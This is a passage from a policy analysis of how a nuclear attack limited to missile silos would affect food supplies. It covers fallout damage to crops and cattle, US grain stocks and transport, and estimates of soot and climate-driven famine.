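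Neither of the two hypothetical attacks in their study is a good match for an attack on today's silos. The smaller was a counterforce attack of about 1,300 megatons, and the larger was nearly twice that size and also aimed at cities. Philippe's simulated attack on the present silos used 360 megatons. The differences between months are therefore a better guide than the percentages.

Crops would be most vulnerable to fallout in early summer, when the winds in Philippe's simulations tended to cause fewer human deaths. The deadliest simulated attack was on 2 December, when the maize harvest is over and the fields are mostly bare.

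### When could farmers go back to work?

Even where fallout doesn't harm the crops, it can ruin a harvest by keeping farmers away when the crops need work. The decay rule gives a rough estimate of how long farmers would have to wait. The table shows the dose from ten hours of outdoor work in the worked example, with the same allowances as before, and in a place with one-tenth as much fallout.

| Time since the explosion | Heavy fallout | One-tenth as much |
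|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 18 rem | 1.8 rem |
| One month | 7 rem | 0.7 rem |
| Three months | 2 rem | 0.2 rem |
| Six months | 0.9 rem | 0.09 rem |

American radiation workers may normally receive up to 5 rem a year. A month after the attack, a farmer in the less contaminated place could plant for a week and stay within that limit. In the more contaminated place, the same week would give the farmer nearly 50 rem, on top of the dose already received in the shelter. Rain would lower these doses by washing some of the fallout into the soil, and a tractor cab would block a little of the remaining radiation.

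Brown and Pilz reached a similar conclusion using a model in which radiation closed fields for only a few weeks, which mattered if those weeks fell at planting or harvest time. They also assumed that the share of land left unused for a year would equal the share of the rural population that died. That seems reasonable for a region but may be too simple for a single farm, because neighbours could take over some of the land and an injured or frightened farmer might leave good land unused.

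OTA thought that fallout would no longer matter to farm workers in most areas after a year. Farmers could shorten the wait by ploughing the fallout under or scraping off the top layer of soil. But someone would have to drive the machine through the contaminated field, and farmers would have to dispose of the scraped soil. Ploughing is easier and would be most useful in early spring, when there is no crop to lose.

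### Radioactive milk, meat and grain

Food becomes dangerous when fallout lands on it or when the plant or animal it comes from has absorbed radioactive atoms. Gamma rays do not make food radioactive. Greene (1966), then research director at the Office of Civil Defense, wrote in *Fallout Contamination of Food and Water* that early deaths from eating or drinking fallout were "highly improbable" and that gamma rays from outside the body were far more dangerous. Contaminated food would mainly cause additional cancers years later.

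Three radioactive elements cause most of the concern:

- **Iodine-131** reaches milk within days of a cow eating contaminated grass and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. It loses half of its radioactivity every eight days, so after 80 days only about a thousandth is left.
- **Strontium-90** behaves like calcium. It passes into milk and then into bone, and takes about 29 years to lose half of its radioactivity.
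- **Caesium-137** behaves like potassium and collects in muscle. It takes about 30 years to lose half.

The iodine is easier to avoid than the other two. Dairy farmers could feed their cows stored hay, or turn the milk into cheese or powder and keep it for a few months. Families with small children would need another source of milk in the meantime.

Strontium and caesium stay in the soil for decades, but most crops take up relatively little of them. *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout* compared calculated doses from the nuclear tests of the 1950s and 1960s with measurements of American milk from 1960 to early 1963. The two agreed well for iodine and strontium. For caesium, the milk measurements gave a lower figure, as the researchers expected, because people get much of their caesium from meat. Testing only milk would therefore miss some of the caesium people eat.

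Grain is among the safer foods. Storage keeps fallout off grain from the previous harvest, and washing or milling can remove particles from the outside of newly harvested grain. OTA thought that crops should be safe to eat in an emergency after an attack in July or August.

Animals dying of radiation could also provide food. Cattle pass most of the fallout they swallow, and little of it ends up in the meat. The Oak Ridge researchers thought people could eat injured sheep and cattle if farmers slaughtered them before they became seriously ill. Animals with a lethal dose often develop blood infections and a fever, and normal inspection rules forbid the sale of their meat. Bell and Cole thought thorough cooking would probably make it safe. Farmers would have only a week or two to slaughter the animals and would need cold storage for the meat.

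OTA expected the authorities to relax their safety standards, because a small extra risk of cancer would be "preferable to starvation". They would then have to distinguish slightly contaminated food from dangerously contaminated food, which would take many radiation meters and people who knew how to use them.

### How much of the herd and the cropland is at risk?

The American herd has shrunk since 1970, to about 87 million cattle. One way to estimate how many are at risk is to compare where cattle live with Philippe's fallout maps. In five states, most people live where the average outdoor dose in his simulations is above 1 gray, or roughly 100 roentgens. The Oak Ridge team expected grazing animals to become much less productive above that level.

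The table gives approximate shares of the national totals in the mid-2020s. The two groups of states overlap, so adding the rows together would count some states twice.

| States | Cattle | Wheat area | Maize area |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with silos (Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska, Colorado) | One-sixth | One-third | One-sixth |
| States where most people live above the 1-gray average (Montana, North Dakota, South Dakota, Nebraska, Minnesota) | One-sixth | One-third | Three-tenths |

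No single attack would contaminate all of this land. As a rough illustration, if one attack gave at least 1 gray to between a quarter and three-quarters of the farmland in the second group, that dose would reach about 4 to 12 million cattle, or 4 to 13 percent of the national herd. Many would survive, especially those in barns and feedlots, but cattle on the most contaminated pastures would die.

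Fewer crops than livestock would die, because crops can withstand more radiation. Philippe's attack would release about 180 megatons of fission energy if fission supplied half of the yield. If 60 percent of the radioactivity came down as local fallout and the wind spread it perfectly evenly, about 110,000 square miles could receive a two-week dose of 3,000 rem, enough to halve a typical wheat or maize crop. That area is about a quarter of the land in the second group of states and has around 8 percent of the country's wheat and maize.

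Real fallout would be much less even, with some places receiving many times the dose needed to kill a crop and others too little to matter, so the damaged area would probably be smaller. Beta rays, very young plants or a harvest farmers could not reach would increase the losses. So would a wind towards Iowa, which is outside both groups and grows about a seventh of the country's maize. A rough range for the losses from an attack on today's silos is from almost none of the maize crop in late autumn to about a tenth of the year's wheat and maize in late spring.

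Farmers could sow most of the lost fields again the following year. Cattle take longer to replace, because a cow usually has only one calf a year. Bell, Sasser and West estimated that rebuilding the breeding herd after a 90 percent loss would take about 11 years, compared with about one year for pigs and poultry. A silo-only attack would probably kill a far smaller share of the nation's cattle, but some ranching counties near the silos could lose nearly all of theirs.

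## Would survivors in the attacked country run out of food?

The United States would almost certainly still have enough food. It grows several times as much food energy as its people need, and fallout from an attack on today's silos would probably destroy no more than about a tenth of a year's wheat and maize. The food is much less certain to reach everyone in time.

The argument for expecting a famine is that fallout would kill farm animals and ruin crops, people would use up the stored food, transport and farm supplies would fail, and survivors would starve. The early steps are the easiest to check because the government publishes figures for harvests and stocks.

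### How much food there is

About 340 million people live in the United States. If each needs an average of 2,300 kilocalories (kcal) a day, together they need about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ kcal a year. A tonne of maize contains roughly 3.65 million kcal, so a little under 80 million tonnes would provide enough calories for everyone for a year.

The 2026 maize harvest is about five times that. In November the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) put the crop at 15.9 billion bushels, or 404 million tonnes, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026). The table's figures for other crops, exports and leftover stocks are October forecasts from USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026). The animal feed and ethanol figures are for the previous season, from DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Reports Summary* (2025).

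| | Million tonnes | Years of food energy for the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| **Harvests** | | |
| Maize | 404 | 5.2 |
| Soybeans | 124 | 1.9 |
| Wheat | 42 | 0.5 |
| **Where the maize goes** | | |
| Animal feed | 155 | 2.0 |
| Ethanol | 142 | 1.8 |
| Exports | 84 | 1.1 |
| **Left over at the end of the season** | | |
| Maize | 46 | 0.6 |
| Wheat | 20 | 0.2 |
| Soybeans | 9 | 0.1 |

The maize, soybean and wheat harvests together contain enough energy to feed the country for about seven and a half years. The wheat crop is the smallest since 1970, but this hardly changes the total, because maize and soybeans provide more than nine-tenths of the energy.

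The leftover stocks would last about 11 months. In November, USDA lowered its forecasts for maize and soybean stocks, according to AgriNews' *USDA projects tighter crop ending stocks* (2026), so the true figure may be a little lower. The physician Alexander Leaf similarly estimated that the stocks of the 1980s would last about a year. His *Food and Nutrition in the Aftermath of Nuclear War* (1986) is the best-known argument that survivors of an all-out war would starve.

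These figures show each crop's stocks at their lowest point, just before the new harvest. Wheat stocks are lowest at the end of May, when much of the previous year's maize is still in storage. Maize and soybean stocks are lowest at the end of August, after farmers have brought in the new wheat. The country therefore always has more food in store than the 11 months suggest. An attack in late spring would do the most harm to crops, but at that time of year farms and grain elevators still hold several months' supply of maize.

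### How large a loss would cause a shortage?

If Americans ate the three crops themselves, the country could lose about 87 percent of the harvest before it ran short of calories. If a third of what remained rotted, was used as seed or was lost in milling, the country could still lose about 80 percent, roughly eight times the largest loss that seems likely from an attack on the silos.

If the country lost a tenth of its maize harvest, about 40 million tonnes, nobody would need to live on animal feed. The government could make up the loss by halving exports, which would pass the shortage on to other countries, or by cutting ethanol production by a little over a quarter.

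Brown and Pilz made a similar comparison in 1969 for a hypothetical 1,300-megaton counterforce attack in June 1975. They estimated that 80 percent of the population, 72 percent of the food supply and 83 percent of the feed crops would survive. There would be enough food for each survivor to have 2,760 kcal a day.

This result looks reassuring partly because so many people would have died. The study assumed a population of 226 million, so the attack would have killed about 46 million, more than twice the highest official estimate for silos alone. If everyone had survived, the same food would have provided about 2,200 kcal per person a day. That is slightly below the average need used here, but people could have made up the difference by eating some of the maize meant for animals.

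The 1969 attack also spared the grain belt more than most other regions. Brown and Pilz warned that an attack concentrated on the Midwest might leave too little food for the East. An attack on silos would be closer to that case than their example was, because most of the fallout would start in the northern plains. But it would use little more than a quarter of the explosive power of their example, and about 70% of the country's maize area is outside the five states worst affected on average in Philippe's simulations.

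### What losing livestock would do to the food supply

Killing farm animals removes meat, milk and eggs from the food supply, but it also leaves more grain for people. Americans got almost half of their calories from animal products in the 1960s, according to Brown and Pilz, and get closer to 30 percent today. If every farm animal died, people would lose about a third of their food energy, but the maize those animals would have eaten contains two years' worth of food energy for the population.

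The attack would kill far fewer animals than that. If it killed a tenth of the animals that eat grain, about 15 million tonnes of maize would become available, enough energy for almost 70 million people for a year. But most of the cattle that died would be on pasture, where they eat little grain. A typical beef animal spends a year or more on grass before about five months of fattening in a feedlot, so much of the grain saved by its death would become available months after the attack.

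A diet of maize would keep people alive for a while but not healthy. Maize protein is short of two amino acids that the body can't make, so the 60 grams or so of protein in 2,300 kcal of maize (about 630 grams) is less adequate than it sounds. People who live mainly on untreated maize can also develop pellagra, a niacin-deficiency disease that was once common in the American South.

Soybeans would solve most of the protein problem. A hundred grams a day would add about 36 grams of good protein and 20 grams of fat. Giving everyone that much for a year would take about 12 million tonnes, a tenth of the crop. People would have to cook the beans thoroughly, because raw soybeans interfere with digestion. They would also need other food for vitamins, and small children would need something easier to eat.

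In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, OTA suggested that people might have to eat the animals' feed if the attack badly damaged food crops. The country might then take many years to rebuild its herds, and meat would be "a scarce luxury" until it did. This seems too pessimistic for an attack on today's silos. The likely crop loss is too small to force people to eat most of the feed, and pigs and poultry breed quickly. Beef and milk could be expensive for much longer than pork and poultry.

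Healthy animals outside the fallout area could also die if their feed did not arrive. The American poultry industry is concentrated in the Southeast, far from the silos, but it depends on grain from the Midwest and on electricity for ventilation. If trains stopped running for several weeks, farmers would have to slaughter their chickens early, which would bring a brief glut of meat followed by a shortage.

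### Getting the food to people

Most of the grain is a long way from most of the people. Brown and Pilz calculated that the grain belt produced enough food for five times its own population, while the Northeast could feed only two of every 13 residents. Unprocessed food travelled an average of about 650 miles to a processor, and the processed food travelled almost 400 more to the consumer. According to Leaf, Massachusetts received more than three-quarters of its food from other states and had only a few days' supply on hand.

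Moving enough food to keep survivors alive would be a small job by the standards of American freight. If everybody lived on maize, the country would need to move about 215,000 tonnes a day, enough to fill about 20 long grain trains or 11,000 large trucks. If each truck made a round trip of 2,000 miles in four or five days, this would take a fleet of about 50,000 trucks, less than 2 percent of the country's tractor-trailers. They would burn roughly 80,000 barrels of diesel a day, around 2 percent of normal use.

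This calculation leaves out the last few miles to people's homes and assumes that someone knows where to send each truck. But it shows that transport problems alone would cause a famine only if the freight system broke down almost completely. A system working at a tenth of its normal capacity could still move enough food to keep people alive, if it carried food first.

The breakdown would also have to last for weeks to cause mass starvation. Ten Irish republican prisoners who refused food in 1981 died after 46 to 73 days, so most healthy adults with water could survive a few weeks with very little to eat. Babies who depend on formula, people with diabetes, frail older people and anyone without heat in winter would be in danger much sooner.

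#### Roads, radiation and workers

An attack on the silos would leave nearly all roads, railways, ports and warehouses intact, but fallout would close some of the main east-west routes across the northern plains. Suppose a driver spent four hours crossing ground as contaminated as in the earlier worked example, with the same allowances for rough ground and newer dose rates. The dose outside the truck would be about 75 rem two days after the attack, about 7 rem after two weeks and less than 3 rem after a month. The cab would block some of this radiation. Dispatchers could send most food by southern routes at first, then reopen the northern ones after a few weeks and limit how often each driver used them.

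Near the silos, a person who walked for an hour to find food on the second day could receive a dose of 20 rem, so an adult sheltering in a good basement would usually be safer going hungry for a week or two than going out. The radiation would also make it dangerous to deliver food there. Several million people might need food brought to them, or help to leave, before their own supplies ran out.

The larger problem could be workers staying at home in places with no fallout. People in Atlanta or Los Angeles would not know whether more missiles were coming. If the government told everyone to shelter, or people decided to do so themselves, lorry drivers, warehouse staff and power-plant operators would stay at home too. Work could stop almost everywhere, even if the attack contaminated only a small part of the country.

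Such a stoppage would probably end within weeks if the war ended. Hunger would give people a reason to go back to work, and those outside the fallout could do so safely. If the war continued, or if people kept expecting their own city to be attacked next, the stoppage could last long enough for people to starve to death.

#### Mills, electricity and money

Processing would limit the choice of food more than the amount. American mills grind about 26 million tonnes of wheat for food each year, based on a forecast from USDA (2025). That wheat contains about a third of the country's food energy, though white flour would provide less because milling removes the bran. Other foods would have to supply the rest. Mills that grind maize for animals could also grind it for people, though less cleanly, and people with enough fuel for long cooking could boil the kernels whole.

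Mills, cold stores and water pumps need electricity. Brown and Pilz thought farms could cope with a few days without power unless they had to pump water for animals, though many dairy and poultry farms would lose production. The explosions would damage electrical equipment near the silos but would not cause a nationwide electromagnetic pulse. A regional blackout is still possible, and if it spread to other parts of the grid, it would interrupt food processing, refrigeration and fuel pumps at the same time.

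The payment system is a newer weakness. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025), in *Global Nuclear Effects*, warn that even one nuclear weapon could set off disruptions across markets, supply chains and digital networks. Most American shoppers pay with cards, and poor households receive food aid on them. If the card networks failed, people could be unable to buy food even where shops were full. Rising prices could also leave people unable to buy food, though more slowly, because grain owners might hold back stock in the hope of selling it for more.

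Brown and Pilz thought that ordinary markets might not get food to consumers in time, even if the country had enough. Governments have simple remedies, including free food, rationing and price controls, but officials would have to act within days and know where the food was. Brown and Pilz proposed that the Department of Agriculture use its network of county agents to track supplies and needs, and they called management the key to the whole problem.

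### Fuel and fertiliser

Stored food would feed the country for most of the first year. After that, survival would depend on the next harvest. Brown and Pilz, of the Stanford Research Institute, looked for weak points in American farming that fallout studies had missed. They examined fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, fuel, electricity and animal production, and concluded that fuel and fertiliser were the most serious weaknesses.

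They wrote that without fuel, growing field crops the American way would be almost impossible. Machines plant and harvest all the main crops, and the country no longer has enough draught animals or farm workers to replace them. Tractors burn about half their yearly fuel between April and July, so a shortage in December would matter much less than one in May.

Brown and Pilz estimated that an enemy could halve American refining capacity by striking a few areas, and that this could reduce farm output by up to 40 percent. They described the assumption behind that figure as close to the worst imaginable. A silo-only attack would not target refineries. Fuel could still run short if refinery workers stayed at home, power failed or the armed forces took a large share, but the refineries would survive and could be restarted.

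Brown and Pilz estimated that without fertiliser, the maize crop of the 1960s would have fallen from 4.1 billion to 2.3 billion bushels, and the wheat crop from 1.3 billion to 765 million. If half of the fertiliser industry survived, crop losses would be no more than about 20 percent, because the first few pounds of fertiliser on a field raise the yield much more than the last few.

In a second study from the institute, *Agricultural Vulnerability in the National Entity Survival Context* (1970), Brown and Kruzic tested whether these conclusions were too optimistic. For each uncertain input, they chose a "worst case" value that they thought had less than a 10 percent chance of being too mild. They also varied the attack from 100 to 100,000 megatons. Crop and livestock losses rose gradually with the size of the attack, most steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 megatons. Philippe's attack on today's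 silos, at 360 megatons, is below the range where losses rose most steeply.

Their results depended most on whether they assumed the attacker was trying to do as much damage as possible to farming. An attack on missile silos would not have that aim, but many of the silos are in wheat country. It could therefore damage wheat more than a randomly placed attack of the same size, although it would do much less harm than one designed to destroy the harvest.

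Brown and Kruzic found that farmers were becoming more dependent on fertiliser, especially nitrogen, which many crops use up in a single season. Phosphate and potash last longer in the soil, which would help farmers through a break in supply. Most American potash now comes from Saskatchewan, the Canadian province just north of the missile fields, and fallout could interrupt the railways that carry it. Nitrogen plants were concentrated near natural gas supplies in states such as Louisiana and Texas, far from the silos. In 1970 they could make 50% more than they were producing, so the loss of a few plants would not necessarily have caused a shortage.

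More recent work supports the emphasis on these supplies. Kiparisov and Folberth (2026), in *Cascading disruptions in natural gas, fertilizers, and crops*, identify the supply chains leading to the farm as the main bottlenecks in the world's food system. They calculate that half of humanity lives in countries with less than three months of food in stock. The United States is better placed than those countries, but its farmers also depend on nitrogen fertiliser made from natural gas.

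Even if the worst estimates are combined, the United States would have enough maize to meet its population's energy needs. Suppose that fallout destroys a tenth of the 2026 maize crop, that losing all fertiliser reduces yields as much as in the 1969 study and that a fuel shortage then removes another 40 percent. About 120 million tonnes of maize would remain, containing one and a half times the energy the population needs. Soybeans would add to this, since they get much of their nitrogen from the air. But nearly all the maize would have to go to people, leaving almost none for export or ethanol, and farmers could keep far fewer animals.

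### Recovery or mass starvation?

Published judgements of what would happen to survivors range from a fairly quick recovery to social collapse. They are easier to compare with the type of war beside each one:

| Source | War considered | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Pilz | Counterforce attack of 1,300 megatons | Enough food for survivors, but markets might not deliver it | Calculated survival of people, crops and animals |
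| *The Effects of Nuclear War* | Counterforce attack, with silos alone as a variant | The economy would recover, but meat could be scarce for years | Expert judgement |
| Daugherty and colleagues | Several attacks, including one on all nuclear forces | Indirect deaths could equal or exceed direct ones | A warning, not a calculation |
| Leaf | All-out war | Millions would starve | Argument from stocks, transport and dependence on farm supplies |
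| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Even a "limited" exchange | Failures could spread through food, power, water and finance | Research on connected systems and disasters |

OTA was the most optimistic about recovery. It wrote that after a counterforce attack, "economic viability would not be at issue", because the attacker would not have tried to destroy the economy. The United States could restore production and feed itself, with only slightly less capacity for growth, and the main task would be to end the disorganization.

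That judgement is about the country as a whole, and an economy can recover even after many people have died. OTA expected markets to be severely disrupted, with disputes over contracts and over who should bear the losses. It thought money would keep its value "once people were confident that the war had ended". Before then, anyone who expected another attack soon would have good reason to keep food instead of selling it.

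Leaf expected money to become almost worthless and desperate people to raid food stores. His argument depends on an enemy destroying roads, railways, ports and fuel supplies and killing millions of people in the cities. He also expected smoke to cool the climate. His facts about the distance between farms and cities also apply to a silo-only attack, but most of the destruction he described does not, so his essay is not evidence that such an attack would cause mass starvation.

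Daugherty and colleagues warned that indirect deaths could match or exceed direct ones. Their warning is harder to dismiss because it covered a counterforce attack. But it came at the start of a paper that also dealt with attacks on city centres and factories, and it did not distinguish deaths caused by hunger from those caused by exposure and disease.

The warning could come true after a silo-only attack even without a famine. Philippe's average of 1.4 million direct deaths is about 0.4 percent of the population. Roughly 3 million Americans die in a normal year, so a 50 percent rise in the death rate for one year would add about 1.5 million deaths, slightly more than the direct toll. Interrupted medical care, dirty water, cold homes and infections could cause much of that increase while food was still plentiful. The extra deaths would match the 15 million at the top of the 1986 range for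 silos only in a far worse collapse.

Nick Ritchie of the University of York raises a modern version of Leaf's concern in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (October 2026). He argues that food, water, energy, trade and finance now depend closely on one another and that their operators have favoured efficiency over resilience. Even a limited exchange could raise food prices sharply, shut down water and power systems and overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

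Ritchie identifies a gap in the older studies. Brown and Pilz looked at fertiliser, fuel and electricity separately, and said they had not considered how problems in one might affect another. A power failure can stop fuel pumps, and without fuel, repair crews can't restore the power. Supermarkets also hold less spare stock than they would if they expected deliveries to stop. The combined loss could therefore be much larger than the sum of the separate losses.

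But connected systems can also recover together. Restoring power to a refinery helps restore transport, which brings more fuel to power stations and more workers to both. Operators would still have most of their equipment and staff, and could organize repairs from undamaged cities. Cascading failures make a serious hunger crisis plausible, especially for poor people in cities far from the grain belt. There is much less reason to expect most survivors to starve when months of food are in storage and emergency deliveries would need only a small part of the transport system.

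Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the disagreement:

- **A combined simulation.** Researchers could feed Philippe's daily fallout maps into models of railways, roads, electricity and food warehouses, and then calculate how many days each county would go without deliveries.
- **Stocks close to consumers.** National grain figures do not show how much ready-to-eat food is in homes, shops and local warehouses.
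- **Workers' behaviour.** Surveys and past disasters could give a range for how many drivers, grid operators and warehouse staff would report for work, though a nuclear attack would be more frightening than any disaster in the record.
- **Repair times.** The crucial number is how long fuel, power and freight would stay below the small amount needed for emergency food.

If such a simulation showed deliveries resuming in most cities within two or three weeks, OTA's judgement would look about right. If it showed large areas without food for two months, the 1986 warning would deserve much more weight. The simulation would also have to assume that the war stopped after the attack on the silos, which a food model cannot test.

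### Would Russia or China fare differently?

Russia also has a large food surplus. USDA expects it to export 40 million tonnes of wheat in the 2026–27 season, the lowest in five years because of disruption from fighting around the Black Sea. That wheat alone contains slightly more energy than Russia's roughly 145 million people need in a year. The Soviet Union of the late 1970s imported large amounts of grain, so older concerns about Soviet food supplies do not apply to Russia today.

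Fallout could still do serious damage to Russian farming. Tatishchevo is in the grain country near the Volga, and Dombarovsky is near the wheat lands of the southern Urals and northern Kazakhstan. Getting food to Moscow might be a more urgent problem. Fallout from Kozelsk could blow towards the capital, where many people would be sheltering or ill and would need food from other regions. Stopping exports would keep more grain in the country, but this would help only as long as the railways could carry it.

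China has a smaller margin than the United States because it has about four times as many people to feed. At the same 2,300 kcal a day, its people need the energy in roughly 320 million tonnes of maize each year. China grows about twice that much grain, though farmers feed a large part of it to animals. It also holds about half of the world's stored wheat and well over half of its stored maize. World stocks of the two crops are about 556 million tonnes, so China's share could provide most of a year's food energy.

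China's new silos are in deserts with few crops, so the main danger to food would be fallout farther east, on the crowded farmland of the North China Plain. A spring attack on Ordos with the wind blowing southeast could contaminate winter wheat a few weeks before harvest. In December, when the wind more often carries fallout towards Beijing, the wheat would be dormant and last year's grain would be in storage. The authorities would then have to feed a contaminated city of 21 million people from reserves elsewhere in the country.

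## Could a silo-only war cause famine in the rest of the world?

A silo-only war would probably not cause a famine abroad by changing the climate. The best-known estimate of a worldwide nuclear famine, about 5 billion deaths, is for a war in which 4,400 warheads explode over cities. Fires around missile silos would make far less soot than the smallest war in the same study. Dust from the explosions could cool northern farmland slightly for a year or so. The larger danger for people abroad is that the United States or Russia might stop exporting grain, which would hurt poor countries that import much of their wheat.

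### How fires dim the sun

Soot is the black part of smoke, made of fine carbon particles that form when fuel burns without enough oxygen. A simple formula gives the amount a fire produces:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, used this approach. Its committee of scientists did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout, but examined the evidence for each step between the explosions and their effects on people.

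Soot changes the climate only if it rises above the rain, which washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Particles can last for years in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 6 to 10 miles up and has no rain. The hottest fires push smoke straight into the stratosphere. Soot that starts lower can also climb, because it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air.

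Smoke from large wildfires in 2017 took a few weeks to reach the stratosphere and then moved around the Earth for more than eight months, according to Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating*. It disappeared much sooner than researchers had calculated because reactive oxygen in the air broke it down. The Canadian fires of that year and the Australian fires of 2019–20 produced between 0.3 and 1 teragram (Tg, a million tonnes) of smoke, of which only about 2% was soot.

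Cities supply most of the smoke in the standard scenarios because they contain so much fuel. A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, needs about 40 kilograms of burnable material per square metre. Grassland has about half a kilogram and temperate forest about 11.5. Nuclear war researchers have assumed 11 tonnes of burnable material for each city resident and 20 grams of soot for each kilogram burned. By those figures, making 5 Tg of soot would require burning the homes, workplaces and possessions of about 23 million people.

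Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also found that cities would supply most of the smoke. In an internal report that is now public, *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983) assumed an all-out war of about 5,300 megatons against military sites, industry and cities. They estimated that it would produce 208 Tg of smoke, about 150 Tg from cities and 58 Tg from forests, and would cool land in the Northern Hemisphere by an average of 5 to 10°C. That war has about 15 times the explosive power of Philippe's simulated attack on the American silos, and most of its smoke comes from cities, which a silo-only attack would not hit.

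### Smoke from the missile fields

The land around the American silos is mostly grass and crops. Bush and Small (1986) calculated in *Nuclear Winter Source-Term Studies* that a 500-kiloton explosion just above a field of green wheat would burn or char plants within a little over a mile and partly dry out those as far as three miles away. Each explosion would make about 0.0002 Tg of smoke, so 900 would make less than 0.2 Tg.

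Green plants are hard to ignite because the heat first has to boil off their water. Bush and Small note that no nuclear test in Nevada or the Pacific ignited living vegetation. At one Nevada test, a stand of transplanted conifers received enough heat to burn but gave off steam that apparently shielded it.

Dry grass and ripe wheat would burn much more easily. The silos are about six miles apart, so 450 of them take up around 17,000 square miles. A 500-kiloton airburst could start fires over about 75 square miles, by the National Academies' figures. A surface burst gives off less heat, but in dry weather the fires around neighbouring silos could still meet. As a rough upper estimate, the table gives the soot if all 17,000 square miles burned, using measurements from real wildfires. The last row is only for comparison, since forest covers little of the missile fields.

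| Vegetation | Fuel burned per square metre | Soot |
|---|---|---|
| Dry grass | 0.43 kg | 0.01 Tg |
| Ripe wheat | 1.7 kg | 0.04 Tg |
| Temperate forest | 7.0 kg | 0.17 Tg |

The smallest war in the famine study puts 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, about 500 times the figure for grass and 30 times the figure for forest. Grass fires could spread far beyond the missile fields, but even if they burned ten times the area, more land than Montana, they would make only about 0.1 Tg. Most of that soot would also stay low enough for rain to remove it. The world's wildfires make an estimated 2 to 4 Tg of soot in an average year without causing anything like a nuclear winter.

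Towns and oil near the silos could also burn. Probably fewer than a million people live among the silos, and completely burning towns with a million residents in total would add about 0.2 Tg of soot. The Minot missile field overlaps North Dakota's oil country, and burning oil produces a lot of soot, roughly 40 to 50 grams per kilogram. But producing 5 Tg of soot would require burning at least 100 million tonnes of oil, well over a year of the state's production.

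Attacks on other countries' silos would add little soot. Some Russian silos are in or near forest. If 40 square miles of forest burned around each of the 150 or so, the fires would make about 0.06 Tg of soot. China's three new silo fields are in deserts, where there is little to burn.

Scientists once expected much more smoke from the countryside. Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, the paper that made the idea famous, assumed that a large war would burn about 190,000 square miles of wildland and produce 80 Tg of smoke. Small and Bush (1985), in *Smoke production from multiple nuclear explosions in nonurban areas*, then estimated the smoke from rural military sites using the sites' locations, vegetation and weather. They expected 10 to 100 times less fuel to burn than earlier studies had. Other scientists questioned some of their assumptions, and a later analysis raised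 their fuel estimate about tenfold.

The disagreement was about rural targets in a large war, many of them in forests, so it matters less for the grasslands around American silos. Turco and colleagues also assumed that soot made up 30 percent of wildland smoke. Smoke measured from forest fires contains less than a tenth as much soot as other carbon. At that ratio, even their 80 teragrams of smoke would contain only several teragrams of soot.

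### The study behind the 5 billion deaths

Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published the famine study in Nature Food in 2022. They modelled wars that put between 5 and 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. All the soot in these wars comes from warheads that explode over urban targets.

The researchers used a climate model to calculate the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight. They fed these into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and into a model of sea fishing. For other crops, they assumed the same average loss as for the four they modelled. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten their stored food. The main death estimates assume that countries don't trade food with each other.

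They also tried three ways of handling livestock:

- Farmers keep animals as before and give them the usual share of the harvest.
- People eat half of the crops that animals would normally get, and farmers feed the other half to animals.
- Farmers stop keeping animals after the first year, and people eat some or all of the feed crops.

The death estimates in the table use the second of these. They count the people who would starve by the end of the second year if everyone else received just enough to live on, an average of 1,911 kcal a day.

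| Soot | War | Deaths from the explosions | Deaths from hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan, 100 warheads of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 Tg | India and Pakistan, 500 warheads of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | United States, its allies, Russia and China, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The estimate of about 5 billion deaths therefore applies only to the 150 Tg war. In that war, the world's cropland cools by almost 15°C at the worst point, and crops produce about 90 percent fewer calories three to four years after the war. In the 5 Tg war, cropland cools by up to 1.5°C, and crops produce 7 percent fewer calories on average over the first five years. That would still be the largest drop since worldwide records began in 1961.

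Much of the 255 million total comes from the end of trade, so it would be wrong to scale it down to estimate deaths from a silo attack. Xia and colleagues found that if trade stopped in a year with no war or cooling, countries' own harvests could support only about 95 percent of the world's population, leaving roughly 350 million people without enough food. The total for the 5 Tg war is lower because people in that scenario eat half of the animals' feed. If countries shared food equally, there would be enough for everyone after the 5 Tg war, even if farmers kept as many animals as they could feed in the usual way.

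The study may underestimate crop losses. Its crop model gave smaller losses in the 5 Tg war than a group of six other models did, and it left out killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The researchers also left out some things that would help, such as farmers switching to hardier crops. These uncertainties matter a great deal for a war against cities but much less for a silo-only war, which would put too little soot in the stratosphere to cool the fields noticeably.

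### How much soot would burning cities make?

Researchers still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*). One of the main disagreements is between a group that includes Owen Toon of the University of Colorado and a group led by Jon Reisner of Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory. Both groups have modelled wars between India and Pakistan.

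Toon's group assumes that firestorms burn all the fuel in the area that first catches fire and that each kilogram of fuel makes 20 grams of soot. The National Academies point out that the average in measurements of burning buildings is 7.7 grams. Many studies also assume that every nuclear explosion would start a mass fire, which the Academies think unlikely. A 1991 survey of American cities estimated that they held between 14 and 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, less than the 40 that a firestorm needs.

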